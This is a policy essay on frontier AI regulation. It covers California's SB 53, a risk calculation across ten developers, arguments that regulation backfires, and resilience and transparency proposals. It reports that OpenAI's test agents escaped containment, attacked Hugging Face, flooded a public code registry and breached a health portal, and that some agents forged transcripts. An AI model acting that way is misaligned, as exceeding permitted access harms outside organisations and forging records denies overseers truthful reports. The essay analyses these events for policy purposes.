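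Commentators also disagree about SB 53. According to KQED, the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, and nobody had to report the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less certain. They think only the law's category for deception could apply. That category excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out, but OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception, so the exclusion arguably didn't apply. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nothing published by July showed that the agents had tried to hide their actions. The later finding that some agents forged transcripts makes deception much easier to show. The hardest condition to meet is the increased risk of catastrophe, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

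A duty to report might have helped if it had applied to earlier attacks, though it would not have stopped this one. OpenAI's agents had flooded a public code registry in May and breached an Australian health portal in June. A regulator who knew about both could have asked OpenAI before July how it was containing its agents.

Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the attack that he still thought the law was strong. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that by September Wiener was calling it a mistake that the law did not cover the attack. California's governor had vetoed Wiener's broader bill in 2024 before signing SB 53.

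OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. A duty to monitor would have been much more relevant than the existing duties, because OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a blog commentary, criticizes the remedies proposed in September, such as audits and embedded evaluators, for ignoring the engineering decisions behind the escape. This criticism is fair to most of them, but less so to OpenAI's proposal on security.

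Even a well-written containment rule could have failed to prevent the escape. The agents got out through a flaw that nobody had known about, so OpenAI might have passed an inspection the day before. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener and the legislators who wrote New York's and Illinois's laws expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so in September they asked AI companies to negotiate an independently verified safety pact.

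### Ten developers

The remaining risk also depends on how many developers there are. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances are independent. The probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Nine developers then comply with a rule that cuts their risk to 0.1% each, while the tenth ignores it and stays at 1%. The total becomes

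1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.99 = 1.9%

These risk figures are invented, but they show how a rule can do a lot of good even when one developer ignores it. The tenth developer now accounts for just over half of the remaining risk. The benefit would shrink if the rule made that developer more dangerous, perhaps by leading it to hire reckless staff whom the others had dismissed.

| Situation | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
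|---|---|
| No rule | 9.6% |
| All ten comply | 1.0% |
| Nine comply, tenth stays at 1% | 1.9% |
| Nine comply, tenth rises to 5% | 5.9% |
| Nine comply, tenth rises to 10% | 10.8% |

The rule does net harm only if the tenth developer's risk rises above about 8.7%, nearly nine times its original level. If compliance with a weaker rule cut the other nine developers' risk only to 0.8%, that rule would do net harm once the tenth's risk passed 2.8%.

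The result depends heavily on whether the developers' risks are independent. Developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they may make the same mistake. In the extreme case, a catastrophe would happen only if a flaw they all shared turned out to be dangerous, and then any developer that had not guarded against it would cause one. The chance would be 1% whether ten developers were careless or only one, so the rule would not reduce the risk until the tenth complied. The real situation is probably between full independence and this extreme, which makes the last developer more important than the basic calculation suggests.

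### How a rule could raise the risk

Koonin argues that some kinds of AI regulation are counterproductive as well as futile. A company that found domestic supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its models' weights. He calls regulation that slows Western developers without slowing others "strategic abdication".

In the ten-developer example, if three of the nine move abroad to escape the rule and become twice as dangerous as they were before it, the total risk is 7.4%, still below the 9.6% without the rule. If they become three times as dangerous, the total is 10.2%, so the rule has increased the risk. Koonin gives no evidence of how many companies would leave or how they would then behave. Leaving is also harder than he suggests for a company that needs enormous data centres and American customers. Publishing the weights is easier, but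 it would mean giving away the company's main product.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, describes four ways strict regulation might backfire and illustrates each with a short story.

- **Misdirected effort.** A safety researcher has spent two months looking for dangerous capabilities in a model and wants to continue. Her manager orders her to work only on a legal requirement about recognising faces with tattoos and piercings.
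- **Favouritism.** Regulators approve large training runs by big AI companies and defence contractors, whose applications fit the standard form, but refuse chips for a harmless experiment on how models work.
- **Displacement.** The United States shuts down its AI companies. Researchers move abroad, and within one to four years the world has equally dangerous AI, developed in countries that care less about safety.
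- **Concentration of power.** A licensing law bans useful open models. Everybody has to buy AI from a few large companies, whose profits double and which end up running much of the country.

The essay presents these as illustrations of patterns, not predictions, and gives no probabilities. Displacement is the least convincing objection to current laws because the story depends on a near-total ban. Misdirected effort is more worrying. The ten-developer calculation assumes that compliance makes a developer safer, but if pointless duties distracted safety staff enough to raise the nine developers' risk from 1% to 1.2%, the total would rise to 11.2% without anyone moving abroad.

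In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) expects governments to write bad rules. He argues that politicians have little reason to care about a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside their own country and after the next election. They have strong reasons to race for military AI and to protect well-organised groups at home. For example, governments heavily restricted civilian nuclear power while they built enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other.

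Tabarrok's other main example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, which passed after campaigns by the environmental movement. He says it now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for wind and solar farms, so a law meant to protect the environment obstructs clean energy. He expects campaigners for AI safety to do no better, especially because many of them want a similar system of permits.

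Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, but expect an unregulated race to end worse. At minimum, he wants companies to report their internal systems' capabilities to the public, so that nobody can run a secret AGI project. He doesn't want more regulation of every kind, and he shares part of Tabarrok's worry, because he thinks rules based on testing could end up sparing the biggest companies.

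The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the argument that regulation is worth trying because the alternative is worse. He argued that people who expect disaster are most likely to survive if they are wrong, so they should avoid drastic measures that could themselves do damage, such as giving governments totalitarian power. Kokotajlo answered that the same objection would count against operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. Ngo's objection is a good argument against a world government for AI but a weak one against making companies publish test results.

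Another commenter asked why anyone should trust companies that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies can be more far-sighted than politicians. For example, a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But the judgment-proof problem limits this argument for AI companies, because their owners would pay for only part of the damage from a catastrophe. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, but argues that governments would not reliably improve them.

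The type of rule matters more than either side's general view of government. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they work, for example by making them register models or report incidents. A badly chosen ban could stop useful research, but the main harm from a badly chosen registration threshold is unnecessary paperwork. Most duties in current American frontier AI laws are about process, so the stories about bans and licences have little bearing on them.

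Paperwork can still favour large companies, which have lawyers to do it. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* makes this complaint about audits and embedded evaluators. The $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws reduces the problem by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties.

### Whether incomplete rules are worth having

Whether a rule is worth having depends on how much risk it removes and what it costs. In the main example, the rule cuts the annual risk by 7.7 percentage points. If a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the rule prevents an expected $153 billion of damage a year. Even if every developer were a hundred times safer than in the example, the rule would prevent about $1.6 billion a year. The remaining 1.9% risk is a reason to do more, but it doesn't make the rule less valuable.

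Even if the catastrophe will happen eventually, a lower annual risk is likely to delay it. The chance that it has happened passes 50% after about seven years at 9.6% a year, and after about 36 years at 1.9%. The extra time is valuable in itself, and researchers could use it to find better precautions.

Delay can also do great harm. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, the commenter Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI could prevent all of these deaths, a one-year pause would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo thought that a pause at the right moment would cut it by at least ten points. Barnett doubted this but found it plausible that a pause could cut it by more than 0.7 points.

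Most rules would delay progress by much less than that. By the same reasoning, a test that delayed progress by two weeks would need to cut the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points to be justified. But this reasoning overstates the benefits of AI, which could hardly prevent every death immediately. It also leaves out future generations, whose interests would favour more caution.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, tries to avoid estimating these probabilities by recommending a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Applied strictly, maximin doesn't support an incomplete rule. If the worst outcome is human extinction, it remains possible with or without the rule, so the two policies tie. Tokson's conclusion is reasonable because a rule can make extinction less likely, but that argument needs at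 least a rough estimate of the probabilities.

The remaining risk does count against a rule if people forget about it. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Wiener's first bill, he warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. Koonin has a similar worry about attempts at comprehensive control. If a rule made each project ten times safer but reassured governments enough to allow ten times as many projects, most of the benefit would disappear. A fairly easy remedy is for regulators to say plainly what a test result leaves uncertain.

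### Reducing the remaining risk

Koonin would give up on preventing the development of dangerous AI worldwide and prepare for its arrival. He recommends hardening power grids and other critical infrastructure, getting better at detecting hostile AI systems, and protecting model weights and supply chains from thieves. These defences can work even against a company that ignores the law or a foreign government that never signed a treaty.

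In the ten-developer example, suppose better defences would stop half of all catastrophes, whoever caused them.

| | No rule | Nine of ten comply |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra defences** | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| **Defences stop half** | 4.9% | 0.9% |

Here the defences alone reduce risk less than the rule alone, though with different numbers they could reduce it more. Using both gives the lowest risk, so a government doesn't need to treat resilience as a replacement for regulation.

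Hugging Face's response to the attack is a small example of resilience. It detected the intruders and shut them out by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Smaller organisations may not have the staff to do that.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues give more detailed plans for resilience. They propose giving critical infrastructure operators free access to AI tools that find and repair flaws in widely used software. They also propose using AI to rewrite old code in a programming language that rules out some common types of flaw. In August 2026 they estimated that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, so defenders would have about that long to repair the flaws a new frontier model can find.

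Biological threats are harder to defend against. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment. They recommend screening DNA orders, stockpiling respirators, installing devices that clean indoor air, and spending $80 million a year to look for new pathogens in wastewater and among travellers. Much of this would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

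That is one of their tests for a good policy. They also require that a measure not put careful developers at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. These conditions address several of 1a3orn's objections, but they also exclude some stricter rules that might reduce the risk further.

Koonin's second main recommendation is transparency. Developers in the United States would keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, which a government body could inspect in confidence. Like a bank examiner, the body would stay in regular contact with the companies and could require changes before a problem became a crisis. Koonin prefers this system to approval before release, but warns that it could turn into "compliance theater".

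A legal duty to keep records could also change how companies document dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against writing dangers down, because an opposing lawyer may later show the documents to a jury. If every developer has to record its risks, staying silent is no longer a lawful way to avoid liability. Courts could then compare one company's precautions with those of its competitors.

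Koonin's most doubtful recommendation is to make American leadership in AI a goal in its own right. He argues that the world is safer if American and allied companies lead, because they have real safety cultures and answer to democratic governments. But the escapes disclosed in 2026 happened at two of those companies. The escapes may be known partly because these companies are more open, but they show that American leadership does not remove the risk from the leading companies themselves. A policy of staying ahead also gives those companies a reason to hurry.

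Koonin also wants governments to fund interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. He argues that companies do too little of it because everyone benefits from the findings. If it succeeded, a regulator could look for dangerous tendencies directly and rely less on samples of behaviour. This would help most with harms too rare for even 100,000 clean tests to rule out. Nobody knows when interpretability will be reliable enough for this. Researchers may also use what they learn to make models more capable, as happened with training on human preferences.

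Fist and colleagues would also fund research on verifying AI agreements. They say that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work in this field. One proposal is a competition in which teams agree to limit how they use their computers, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team has cheated. Governments would learn which verification methods fail before relying on them in a treaty.
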